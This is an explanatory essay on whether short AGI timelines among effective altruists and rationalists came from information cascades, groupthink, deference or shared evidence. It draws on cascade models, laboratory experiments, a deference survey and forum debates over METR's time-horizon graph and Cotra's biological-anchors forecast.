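# Groupthink and information cascades as explanations of short AGI timelines in effective altruist and rationalist circles

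## What is an information cascade, and how does it differ from groupthink and deference?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community overlaps with it and is interested in probability, good reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Effective altruists hold much of their public discussion on the EA Forum and rationalists on LessWrong, and many people write on both. People on both sites regularly discuss when there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A person's AGI timeline is their probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. People with "short timelines" think AGI will probably arrive within about ten years, though in 2019 the phrase could mean within twenty.

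When people expect AGI to arrive affects their practical choices. A student who expects it in five years has little reason to start a long doctorate to prepare for work on AI safety, and a funder who expects the same has reason to spend soon. Someone who expects AGI in forty years may sensibly do the opposite. Newspapers also follow the forecasts. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in response to articles in The Guardian and elsewhere about changes in the group's views.

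Many people therefore plan around dates they did not work out themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that everything the community knows about timelines comes from roughly the same ten people. Economists had shown thirty years earlier how a similar pattern can arise among honest people who reason well.

### The cascade model

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has an equally reliable private hint. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint for B cancels the first person's hint for A, leaving only the 51 percent, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there with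 either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. By their definition, people are in a cascade when their best choice, after seeing what others did, is to follow them regardless of their own information. In the model, people decide one after another. Each person has a private signal and sees the earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them.

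Suppose AGI will come either "soon" or "late", and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person looks at some evidence alone and gets a signal that is right two times in three. A "soon" signal therefore doubles the odds of "soon", and a "late" signal halves them. Suppose also that anyone facing a tie follows their own signal.

Ann says "soon", and then Bob does too. Carol can infer that both had "soon" signals, which gives her odds of 2:1 times 2:1, or 4:1, for "soon". Her own signal is "late", so she multiplies 4:1 by 1:2, gets 2:1 for "soon", and says "soon". She would have said the same with a "soon" signal, so Dan, who speaks next, learns nothing from her answer. He starts from the same 4:1 that she did, and so does everyone after him.

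If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled and Carol would have been in Ann's position. The group therefore goes through pairs of speakers until one pair agrees. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability 4/9 and on the wrong one with probability 1/9, so one cascade in five is wrong. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 2 percent. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch let people toss a coin when they face a tie, which makes wrong cascades more common. If *p* is the chance that a signal is right, their formula for the probability of ending in a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. If signals are right two times in three, this is 5/7, so two cascades in seven are wrong.

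Carol is still right to defer, because she would err one time in three on her own and errs one time in five by following the others. But the group as a whole loses accuracy. If a hundred people wrote down their signals before hearing anyone else, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand, whereas the hundredth person in a cascade is still wrong one time in five. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a "herd externality". He points out that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

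Small changes to the model can leave the group with even less information. If the first speaker is slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else follows immediately and the whole group relies on a single signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains that the same happens if looking at the evidence takes any effort at all. Once Ann has spoken, Bob's own research could at most bring him to a tie, so he skips it, and so does everyone after him. This version is probably the closest to AGI forecasting, where forming an independent view takes a lot of work.

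Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in the queue knows that the consensus rests on only two signals, however many people have since joined it. If somebody publishes evidence for "late" that is worth only one private signal, the public odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person with a "late" signal then faces a tie and says "late", so people's statements start to reveal their private signals again. If people settle ties by tossing a coin, even weaker evidence is enough to end the cascade, because nobody can be sure that the second speaker had a "soon" signal.

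### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. The experimenters picked one urn without revealing which, and each subject privately saw a draw from it. The subjects then took turns publicly guessing the urn, and the experimenters paid those who were right. When the first guesses agreed, a subject who reasoned correctly would repeat them whatever she had drawn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses justified one. The subjects did much worse when counting the earlier guesses pointed to the wrong urn, with error rates as high as 50 percent. Some of them may have been counting guesses instead of working out the probabilities.

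Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own experiment to test whether correct probabilistic reasoning caused the cascades. They found little support for this, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. If people outside the laboratory also rely on their own evidence more than the theory recommends, they will fall into cascades less readily than the model predicts, and listeners will learn more from their statements. However, the subjects had no friendships or careers at stake, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people behave in a close community.

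### The 2019 LessWrong series and exact probabilities

LessWrong's list of posts on information cascades includes an early explanation, posted on 6 March 2009 by a user called Johnicholas, who used votes on posts as his example. Three days later another user posted a tool that hides each comment's author and vote count, so that readers can judge the comment before they see what others thought of it.

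On 13 March 2019 a small group of members posted four linked questions about how to understand cascades, how much harm they do, which fields they affect and how to respond. They offered up to $800 in prizes for answers. A commenter on the question about fields, *Distribution of info-cascades across fields?* (Bird Concept and Pace, 2019), described an "anti-cascade", in which everybody thinks an idea is false and in bad taste, so people stop discussing it and disregard the evidence for it. So social learning could in principle have made AGI forecasts too late, as well as too early.

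The series also raised the question of whether people can avoid this problem by reporting a quantity, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. In the simple model they can. After Ann and Bob report, the probability of "soon" is 80 percent. Carol has a "late" signal, so she reports 67 percent. Dan infers her signal from the drop and adds his own. Bikhchandani and colleagues state more generally in their 2021 review that no cascade forms as long as every change in a person's private evidence changes their visible behavior.

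Rounding can break that condition. In the review's example, signals are right seven times in ten, and people may answer only 0, ½ or 1, with a penalty equal to the square of their error. The first person's expected penalty is 0.3 if she follows her signal and 0.25 if she answers ½. She therefore answers ½ whatever her signal is, and nobody learns anything from her. With signals that are right only 51 percent of the time, a scale of 49 possible answers works no better than a scale of three. Evidence about AGI is arguably weak in this sense, and people seldom exchange whole probability distributions in conversation. They say they have short timelines, or they change jobs, and both show only roughly what they believe.

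A person can state an exact probability without revealing what they know. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and then state the probability that the coins match. Both will say 50 percent no matter how often someone asks, although their two results together would show whether the coins match.

The listener also needs to know who has heard whom. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have a "soon" signal, and Bob and Carol have both heard Ann but not each other. Ann reports odds of 2:1, and Bob and Carol each report 4:1. If Dan multiplies the three reports, he gets 32:1, but the three signals support only 8:1. If he knows that Bob and Carol both heard Ann, he can get the right figure by multiplying Bob's odds by Carol's and dividing by Ann's, because both of their reports already include her signal.

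### Double counting

The mistake grows quickly when people repeat a source without adding evidence. Suppose ten people pass on one report that favors "soon" by 2:1. A listener who knows they share a source should stay at 2:1, or 67 percent, but one who treats them as ten independent witnesses multiplies ten 2:1 ratios together and gets 1,024:1, or 99.9 percent.

Economists use the terms "correlation neglect" and "persuasion bias" for the mistake of treating copied opinions as independent evidence. In a strict cascade, by contrast, everyone reasons correctly and the odds stay at 4:1 however long the queue becomes. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which people underestimate how much others are copying and can end up nearly certain of the wrong answer. In one of these models, this happens even though everyone can see everyone else's exact beliefs. This kind of consensus gets harder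 to dislodge as it grows, so consensus in real communities may be less fragile than in the 1992 model.

Forum users apply the term "information cascade" more loosely than economists do. LessWrong's *Information Cascades*, a member-edited reference entry, uses it whenever people update on one another's beliefs and may produce a self-reinforcing opinion that need not match reality. This definition covers double counting as well as the strict cascade.

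### Telling the explanations apart

A person defers when they move towards someone else's belief because that person holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. Social proof means treating other people's belief as a reason for one's own, often because many people hold it. Both can be sensible, and neither has to lead to a cascade. If Carol says "soon" but adds that her own look at the evidence pointed to "late", Dan still learns what she found. Forum members use the term "independent impression" for the view she would hold if she gave no weight to whether others agreed.

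Groupthink involves pressure to agree. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea in the 1970s to explain bad decisions by close-knit groups of policymakers, whose members suppressed their doubts because they wanted agreement. Carol, in the cascade, sincerely thinks "soon" is the better bet, whereas in groupthink she would doubt it and keep quiet. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch distinguish cascades from conformity that arises because deviants are punished or because people simply like doing as others do. These kinds of conformity become more robust as more people join.

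Banerjee distinguishes his model from a theory in which people herd to convince an employer that they are right. The diners in his restaurant example only want a good dinner. A researcher who adopts short timelines to look well informed to a funder would fit the employer theory better than Banerjee's.

People can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. If a hundred people read the results of a new AI system and each concludes that AGI is closer, none of them has followed the others. Their agreement is not a hundred separate pieces of evidence, since they all read the same results, but each has checked what those results imply.

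| Explanation | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Information cascade | People cite earlier opinions; their own evidence, if someone asks for it, is more mixed than their stated views; modest news can turn many of them at once |
| Double counting | Confidence rises with the number of voices while the list of original sources stays short |
| Groupthink | Anonymous answers differ from signed ones; dissenters pay a price; the view survives contrary evidence |
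| Deference or social proof | A person's view follows that of a trusted figure or of the people nearby, and changes when theirs does |
| Shared evidence | Views move soon after a public event, including among people with no contact with one another, and people can explain why |

These signs overlap, and agreement alone does little to show which process produced it. People can all act alike while each still uses private evidence, so Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, recorded subjects' beliefs as well as their choices. Outside a laboratory, nobody has a record of the private signals. If forecasts on the forums jump to earlier dates after a new model is released, members may have weighed the new evidence individually, or a few respected people may have done so and the rest followed them. The jump could also be the end of an older cascade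 that had kept everyone's dates too late.

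## What evidence is there that short timelines spread by social proof?

There is no record of members' private signals, so the evidence for social proof is mostly what members have written about themselves and their acquaintances, along with one survey and a small set of interviews.

### The 2019 accusation

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, published *The AI Timelines Scam* on LessWrong. She had in mind an AI organization that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that sharing them would help others build AGI sooner.

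Taylor argued that people seeking funds have a reason to predict AGI soon, because a team that promises it in ten years can justify a larger budget than one that promises it in fifty. Secrecy makes these predictions hard to challenge, since outsiders cannot check the reasons behind them. She also argued that the field treats critics badly, citing a Twitter argument in which AI researchers attacked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long said that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, needed extending before it could reason. Under these conditions, people would hear many predictions of early AGI and few objections, even if the technical evidence were poor.

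Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to the premise about money. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected the "singularity", a point at which AI transforms the world, within ten years. Alexander thought business optimism was irrelevant, since most of the people he knew who pushed short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities also gain from announcing that a technology is dangerous and needs expert guidance.

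Hostility to Marcus turned out to be weak evidence that people were hostile to predictions of late AGI. One of the researchers Taylor had quoted wrote that she had taken him slightly out of context, and she added a link to his explanation. He also said that Marcus himself tended to speak hopefully about AGI arriving fairly soon.

Alexander's main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards late dates. If an investigator could find such examples whichever way the bias ran, finding them should not change anyone's mind. Another commenter wrote that most AI researchers favored late dates because they remembered the "AI winters", when broken promises had cost the field its funding, and because they thought caution looked more scientific.

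Taylor replied that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying. She accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly late dates for AGI, and said people could model it alongside the other distortions. She compared the dispute to a trial, where both sides can always argue something but one case proves stronger. However, a court hears both sides before it decides, and she had presented only one. She also said she would have written a different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for early AGI had convinced her, so readers who were convinced by them had less reason to look for a social explanation. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have tested the claim more directly. Taylor's essay identifies incentives that could distort forecasts but does not measure their effect.

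One of the 2019 commenters, who had worked on practical uses of deep learning, had expected public enthusiasm to collapse. Six years later, they returned to the thread and wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that its boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it. This shows the danger of dismissing a forecast because the forecaster stands to gain from it, which Taylor said she was not doing. It does not settle how short timelines spread, because people can adopt a correct belief for bad reasons.

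### A "social proof cascade" in Berkeley

A later commenter on Taylor's essay, writing after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, made a narrower claim. The commenter wrote that early dates had become something like the default assumption among Berkeley rationalists, although there seemed to be no strong public reasons for them. The commenter thought most people sympathetic to short timelines had come to that view through a "social proof cascade", and that this was hard to see because some of the people they trusted did not show their work, citing the need to keep dangerous information secret.

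Two people disputed this in replies. One argued that the writer Gwern Branwen had by then made a reasonable public case that more computing power alone might be enough to produce AGI. The other did not know anyone who fitted the description. This commenter said that the people they knew with short timelines had either built detailed models or become excited about GPT-3 and other recent progress, and that those who liked to defer "pretty much all have medium or long timelines", because those were the respectable views.

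These are two people's impressions of their own acquaintances, and both could be accurate. A newcomer in Berkeley might pick up early dates from friends, and a university researcher might pick up late ones from colleagues. If the second reply is right, people who defer should have later dates than people who don't, which can at least be checked.

In February 2023 a member of the EA Forum went to Berkeley to ask about social pressure. The member formally interviewed fewer than ten people, spoke casually with about thirty, and published short anonymized stories based on about ten people's experiences. Some of the stories seemed typical to the member, who included others because they were surprising. In one, a young safety researcher avoids asking questions that might make him look stupid, because he came to find mentors and fears they would dismiss him. In another, a man hides his doubts about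 an investment in the AI company Anthropic from friends who work there, partly because he might apply for a job there.

None of these stories is about timelines, although the interviewer had asked people what they thought of the "dominant narratives in Berkeley". They show that some people in the community censored themselves, which groupthink requires, but not that anyone was hiding doubts about early AGI. By the time of publication, several interviewees endorsed their own stories less or not at all.

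A reader who had made several working visits to the area reported that at nearly every social event they attended, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the reader's office, and more than a quarter of the people were discussing AI or effective altruism at any given time. The reader had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington. In such a setting, people can easily hear the same opinion from many others.

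### Whom do people defer to?

In 2022, Clarke had the impression that few people who stated a timeline had worked one out, and that they seldom said where theirs came from. He worried that they would become overconfident, and that groups of people who talked mostly to each other would converge on similar dates without good reason. His post linked to a survey on whom people deferred to, which anyone could take. In October 2022, 91 users of the two forums took it. They ranked the three sources they deferred to most, and could include themselves.

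Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, found that "myself" and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and had written a report that used the brain's computing power to estimate when AGI would arrive. Next came four people, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them:

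- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people before 2030
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy

The overall pattern stayed the same when Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

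They also grouped sources whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra's report formed one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was in a third by himself. The five most-named people, excluding "myself", represent only three clusters. Someone who found that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky agreed would have learned less than if three independent sources had agreed.

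The survey may have understated deference, which would make the many "myself" answers weaker evidence against Clarke's suspicion than they seem. One commenter noted that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because having such views is "cool". Another thought that people might avoid admitting, even to themselves, that they had none. Clarke and McCaffary acknowledged that respondents may have drawn the line between deferring and thinking for themselves in different places. Someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model could reasonably have answered either "myself" or "Cotra". The less popular sources may also have been deferring to the popular ones. On the other hand, the survey invitation appeared in a post about the dangers of deference, so it may have attracted people who already thought they deferred too much.

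The survey is the best evidence that a few people strongly influenced forum members' beliefs about AGI. It is much weaker evidence that they shortened members' timelines, because it did not link respondents' sources to their forecast dates. In August 2022, Cotra put her median at about 2040, which is too late to count as "short" under the ten-year definition. People who deferred to her that autumn would have had medium timelines, as the commenter in the Berkeley exchange had said of people who defer.

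Members also disagreed about what counts as deference. Clarke wrote in the comments that a person who adopts an argument because they find it persuasive is not deferring. Another commenter doubted that people can tell the difference. Someone who hears that AGI is a certain number of years away "because XYZ technical reasons" may think the reasons persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments or never heard them. If this is common, asking people whether they defer will underestimate deference, even if they answer honestly.

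Another commenter described the opposite effect, "anti-deference", in which members become more confident that AGI is near when they see a critic such as Marcus doubt it. Members who reacted this way would be ignoring his arguments, as they would if they copied his conclusion.

### Laboratory insiders and secret reasons

One comment on Clarke's post gives an unusually detailed account of a rumor. In 2018 the commenter spoke to more than a dozen people who said AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said many smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory DeepMind.

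Counting those dozen opinions as independent would have been double counting. But AI did reach the threshold about a year later, as predicted. Hassabis could see unpublished research, so believing him may have been wise. However, the commenter had forgotten what the threshold was, and forecasting the coming year is much easier than predicting when AGI will arrive. According to a December 2018 VentureBeat headline, Hassabis and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said AGI was nowhere close. Trust in insiders could therefore have pushed people towards later dates as well as earlier ones.

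Some replies to Taylor defended secrecy. A researcher who expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together cannot explain this without giving others the idea. Physicists who thought a nuclear bomb was possible had a similar reason to keep quiet. Another commenter replied that such a researcher could still publish a probability distribution and say how much of it rested on reasons they would not share.

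Outsiders still have to guess whether the hidden reasons are any good, or exist at all. One commenter told a story about the Space Shuttle. The American government said the Shuttle would save money, which was obviously untrue. Soviet officials assumed the Americans were acting rationally, concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use, though it had none, and built a copy.

Insiders also have an incentive to say that AGI is near, because investors and recruits like to hear it. Suppose a laboratory employee would say "soon" 90 percent of the time if AGI were near and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing "soon" should then multiply the odds that AGI is near by only 1.5. Hearing "late" should divide them by four, because the employee had little reason to say it unless it was true. Ten colleagues who all say "soon" probably share both their evidence and their incentives, so they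 should count for much less than ten independent reports.

### Is the consensus real?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between the LessWrong writer TsviBT and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Demski says that over the previous few years, the person he had talked to most recently had strongly influenced his timelines. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with TsviBT or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

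This is strong evidence about one person, a specialist who could be expected to hold steadier views than most. His friends presumably gave him arguments, so it does not show pure deference. But the arguments had not changed much between conversations, so whoever he had spoken to last was influencing him more than the evidence could justify. The influence worked in both directions, but if most of a person's friends expect AGI soon, it will usually pull them towards early dates. Demski said that his timelines had shortened on average, and he gave public reasons for his latest change, including OpenAI's release of the reasoning model o1.

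TsviBT wrote in the same debate that he had often asked people who were confident about early AGI to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he argued that most of the resources for reducing existential risk are allocated on the assumption that AGI will arrive within a decade. He called the consensus behind this "somewhat overconfident" and "somewhat unreal", meaning that fewer people had reached it independently than it seemed. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he had been reluctant even to state probabilities, partly because doing so seemed to feed information cascades.

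His clearest example comes from his own career. When people asked him around 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a technical explanation. It was true, but he now thinks he should have said that he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was. A listener would have counted him as independent support for Yudkowsky's strategy, which is how a consensus can look broader than it is. However, the example concerns a choice of research topic, not a date for AGI.

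Forum members have argued about whether this description fits most people with short timelines. One commenter claimed that many of them repeat good arguments that played no part in forming their views. Another objected that it is normal to learn from other people's arguments, and that they had evaluated the ideas they adopted. The first replied that people who have evaluated an idea can discuss examples and open questions, and that many people with short timelines cannot. This would be a useful test if somebody applied it systematically, but a skeptic's memory of unsatisfying conversations is weak evidence. A third person said that people believe most things that are hard to verify on similarly vague grounds.

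A commenter in that discussion answered that timelines are unusual because so many decisions depend on them. The commenter recalled discussing human intelligence enhancement, a project that would take decades, with more than five people connected with funding. All of them had said that it did not matter because timelines were short. The anecdote does not show how the funders formed their views, but it suggests how those views could produce agreement among others. Applicants with slow projects may leave the field or learn not to dispute short timelines, and those who remain will agree more than the original group did, even if nobody has changed their mind.

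### The argument over METR's graph

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a graph of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would be completing month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031.

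Cole Wyeth complained in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) that people were using METR's task length graph to justify a belief in AGI before 2030. He wrote that the graph had few data points and that inventing important new ideas can take people much longer than a month. He was surprised to be the only one making such an obvious point, and thought this raised questions about "our group epistemics". One commenter agreed that it was hard to pull people out of the "AGI IS COMING attractor state", and suggested that fear was spreading through the community and amplifying itself.

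Wyeth's main target was *AI 2027*, but two of its authors pointed out that they had not based its predictions mainly on METR's paper. One said that the scenario was nearly finished before the paper came out, and that the paper's graph was a slight relief and moved their own forecast later. Their median had gone from 2027 to 2028 since the project began, though mostly for other reasons. So the graph did not produce the forecast Wyeth was criticizing. In 2026 he added a note to his post saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

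*Interpreting the METR time horizons post* also objects that many readers took the METR graph as a prediction of AGI within five years. *How to game the METR plot* warns that AI safety researchers were making huge changes to their timelines because of the graph, although only 14 of its tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading systems advanced during 2025. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the graph's popularity shows how easily flawed research can persuade experts when it fits a story they already accept. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stood by the core results but agreed that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

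When many people change their AGI forecasts because of METR's time-horizon graph, there is a risk of counting the same evidence more than once. But anyone could inspect the graph, and several people criticized it openly on the community's own forum, which is not what we would expect from groupthink. Progress also outpaced the graph's trend. At the old rate, the time horizon would have grown about two and a half times in the nine months after publication, but METR's author reported that it had grown about sixfold.

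### Which forecasts get repeated?

Selective repetition could also give people a false picture of expert opinion, even if nobody defers too much or hides their doubts. In late 2025 a critic on the EA Forum argued that people are more likely to repeat a guess that AGI is shockingly close than a guess that it will come in the next century, because the first is more interesting. Suppose experts are split evenly between 2030, 2050 and 2080, and people repeat each 2030 forecast three times as often as each of the others. Then 60 percent of the repeated forecasts will be for 2030, although only a third of the experts believe it.

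The critic contrasted the dates that effective altruists tend to hear with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do any task a person can. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the figures from "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, implied a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2081. However, the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers answered before most of the progress that later changed people's forecasts. Some of the gap could therefore come from newer evidence instead of selective repetition. Measuring the effect would require counting how often people repeat early and late forecasts, which the critic had not done.

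## What else could explain the shift to short timelines?

Taylor, and the commenter who described a "social proof cascade" in Berkeley, thought social influence had led people to predict earlier dates for AGI. Others think social pressure kept people predicting later dates until the evidence became too strong to ignore. People may also have changed their minds because they watched AI improve, or they may talk about early dates more than they believe in them.

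### Did social pressure keep forecasts too late?

Kokotajlo thinks information cascades have mostly lengthened timelines. On LessWrong, another member objected to his calling anything over twenty years "long", pointing out that the most thorough investigation available put the median 35 years away. The member also worried about information cascades, because almost nobody had publicly defended Kokotajlo's earlier dates. Kokotajlo replied that cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were. He wrote that the public finds early dates crazier than late ones, and that people who expect AGI within fifteen years often keep quiet or avoid explaining why, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

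He also cited a poll from *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), a thought experiment in which a fairy makes the world's computers a trillion times faster in 2016. Readers estimated the chance that by the end of 2020 somebody would have built "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Kokotajlo's own answer was 99 percent based on his independent impression, and 90 percent after allowing for other people's judgment and for possibilities he had not thought of. He later wrote that his respondents' independent impressions implied "notably" shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views, but he gave no figures. Kokotajlo estimated that raising the answer from about 50 percent, which matched Cotra's forecast, to 80 percent would move the expected date of transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040.

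The poll suggests that deference was making these people's timelines longer. One would expect this whenever people with unusual views give some weight to everyone else's, and it may have been sensible. For this to be a cascade, other people would also have to treat the resulting later dates as new evidence. The respondents were readers of a post that argued for early dates, so they may not have been typical. In 2026 another forecaster, who put a 50 percent chance on AI fully automating AI research within five years, reported a similar but small effect. Deferring to others made this forecaster's median somewhat later but also raised their probability of very early dates.

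In December 2025, Yudkowsky made a harsher accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected AGI in about thirty years or more and had put the chance of AI ruin below 10 percent. He believed that these views had determined funding decisions and that the funder had promoted them at the expense of better ones. In his account, the staff were earnest but ended up with whatever opinions won approval from the people they cared about. He asked insiders for counterexamples from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because he thought ChatGPT had changed which opinions lowered people's status. He wanted cases where dissenters had controlled substantial money or where the funder had put its reputation behind their views, rather than cases where it had only tolerated dissent.

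One commenter replied that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios, because many staff thought they could do more good there. A later Open Philanthropy report on how quickly AI might take off came out two months after ChatGPT, but a commenter who had helped build its model said that the basic model and argument had existed since December 2021. Another commenter, who had been around in 2022, doubted that Open Philanthropy had controlled what effective altruists thought about timelines. A critic answered that the funder was so secretive about its grants that people had to guess what it wanted, and could conform even if nobody punished them for a particular forecast.

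In 2017 eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, each drew a probability distribution for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others'. The person who ran the exercise reported their medians as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only seventeen years ahead, which contradicts Yudkowsky's description of Oxford. But the eight were colleagues, and earlier conversations may help explain why five of their medians fell within three years of one another.

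Forecasters with less reason to please Open Philanthropy mostly had later dates, when they should have had earlier ones if the funder had been the main source of pressure. One commenter pointed out that Cotra had predicted in 2020 that somebody would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system by 2025. In 2022 superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that the funder had let forecasters know what kind of disagreement it wanted. He said its contest for critiques of its views had given all the prize money to entries arguing for later dates and lower risk. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that almost everyone had underestimated AI.

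This makes it less likely that the funder caused the late dates, but it fits Kokotajlo's broader claim quite well. A funder that wanted to look respectable would have been drawn to outsiders who expected AGI even later. There is also some testimony that people hid early dates. One person recalled a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy and took short timelines seriously. They did not want to say so publicly because they feared others would conclude that AI was important and worth building without seeing the danger.

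### The dispute over Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with existing methods. It then projected when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median estimate was about 2050.

Scott Alexander, who had helped to write *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2026 and blamed its late date mainly on a wrong estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. A commenter suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled the answer beforehand, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. The commenter considered this the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not deceit. The commenter's evidence was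 that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed her changes largely to thinking and talking with people rather than to events in the world.

Alexander had considered this explanation but doubted it. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra did her analysis, so she had little choice about the figure, and rounding it up instead of down would still have given a date much too late. He thought her other inputs were roughly right. The commenter replied that Cotra's later update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress, so in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date by making other reasonable choices.

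The reply shows that Cotra could adjust her answer, but not that social pressure determined how she adjusted it. She moved to about 2040 a few months before ChatGPT came out, after talking with people, many of whom presumably expected AGI sooner than she did. She may have been escaping pressure to give respectable late dates, yielding to pressure to give early ones, or learning from good arguments. The commenter admitted that the social explanation was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Other people can at least check Alexander's explanation, because it includes a claim about a number.

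### Did people respond to the same evidence?

If new evidence changed people's forecasts, outsiders should have moved in the same direction at about the same time, and many did after ChatGPT's release. An October 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues repeated one from 2022. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, and the researchers' estimates of the time left until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers fell by about 30 percent. Few of these researchers are likely to get their forecasts from LessWrong, so social proof in Berkeley is a poor explanation for the change.

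Skeptics of short timelines have shortened their forecasts too. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed in 2025 that "long" timelines had become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years. By 2025, many of them expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which used to count as a short timeline.

Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus changed more dramatically. Over five years, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five, according to a graph by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism. But Metaculus attracts many rationalists and effective altruists, so its forecasts are only partly independent of the community's views.

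The shift to shorter timelines after ChatGPT could also have been the end of a cascade towards late AGI dates, since a modest piece of public news can overturn a cascade. New evidence would still have played an important role. But unlike the simpler explanation, this one depends on many people already having private reasons to expect AGI earlier and keeping them to themselves, as Kokotajlo believed they did.

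In early 2025 the most prominent forecasts predicted AGI very soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that January that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027* came out in April. Kokotajlo had shortened his timelines from 2020 to 2024, but later in 2025 he said they had lengthened by about a year, to a median of the end of 2028. By early 2026 his median was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI and is known for predicting late dates, had meanwhile shortened his timelines since his 2023 forecast.

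These revisions are hard to reconcile with strong groupthink about early AGI, because the best-known advocate of early dates publicly moved his own forecast later. They do not rule out deference, since his readers may have lengthened their timelines only because he did.

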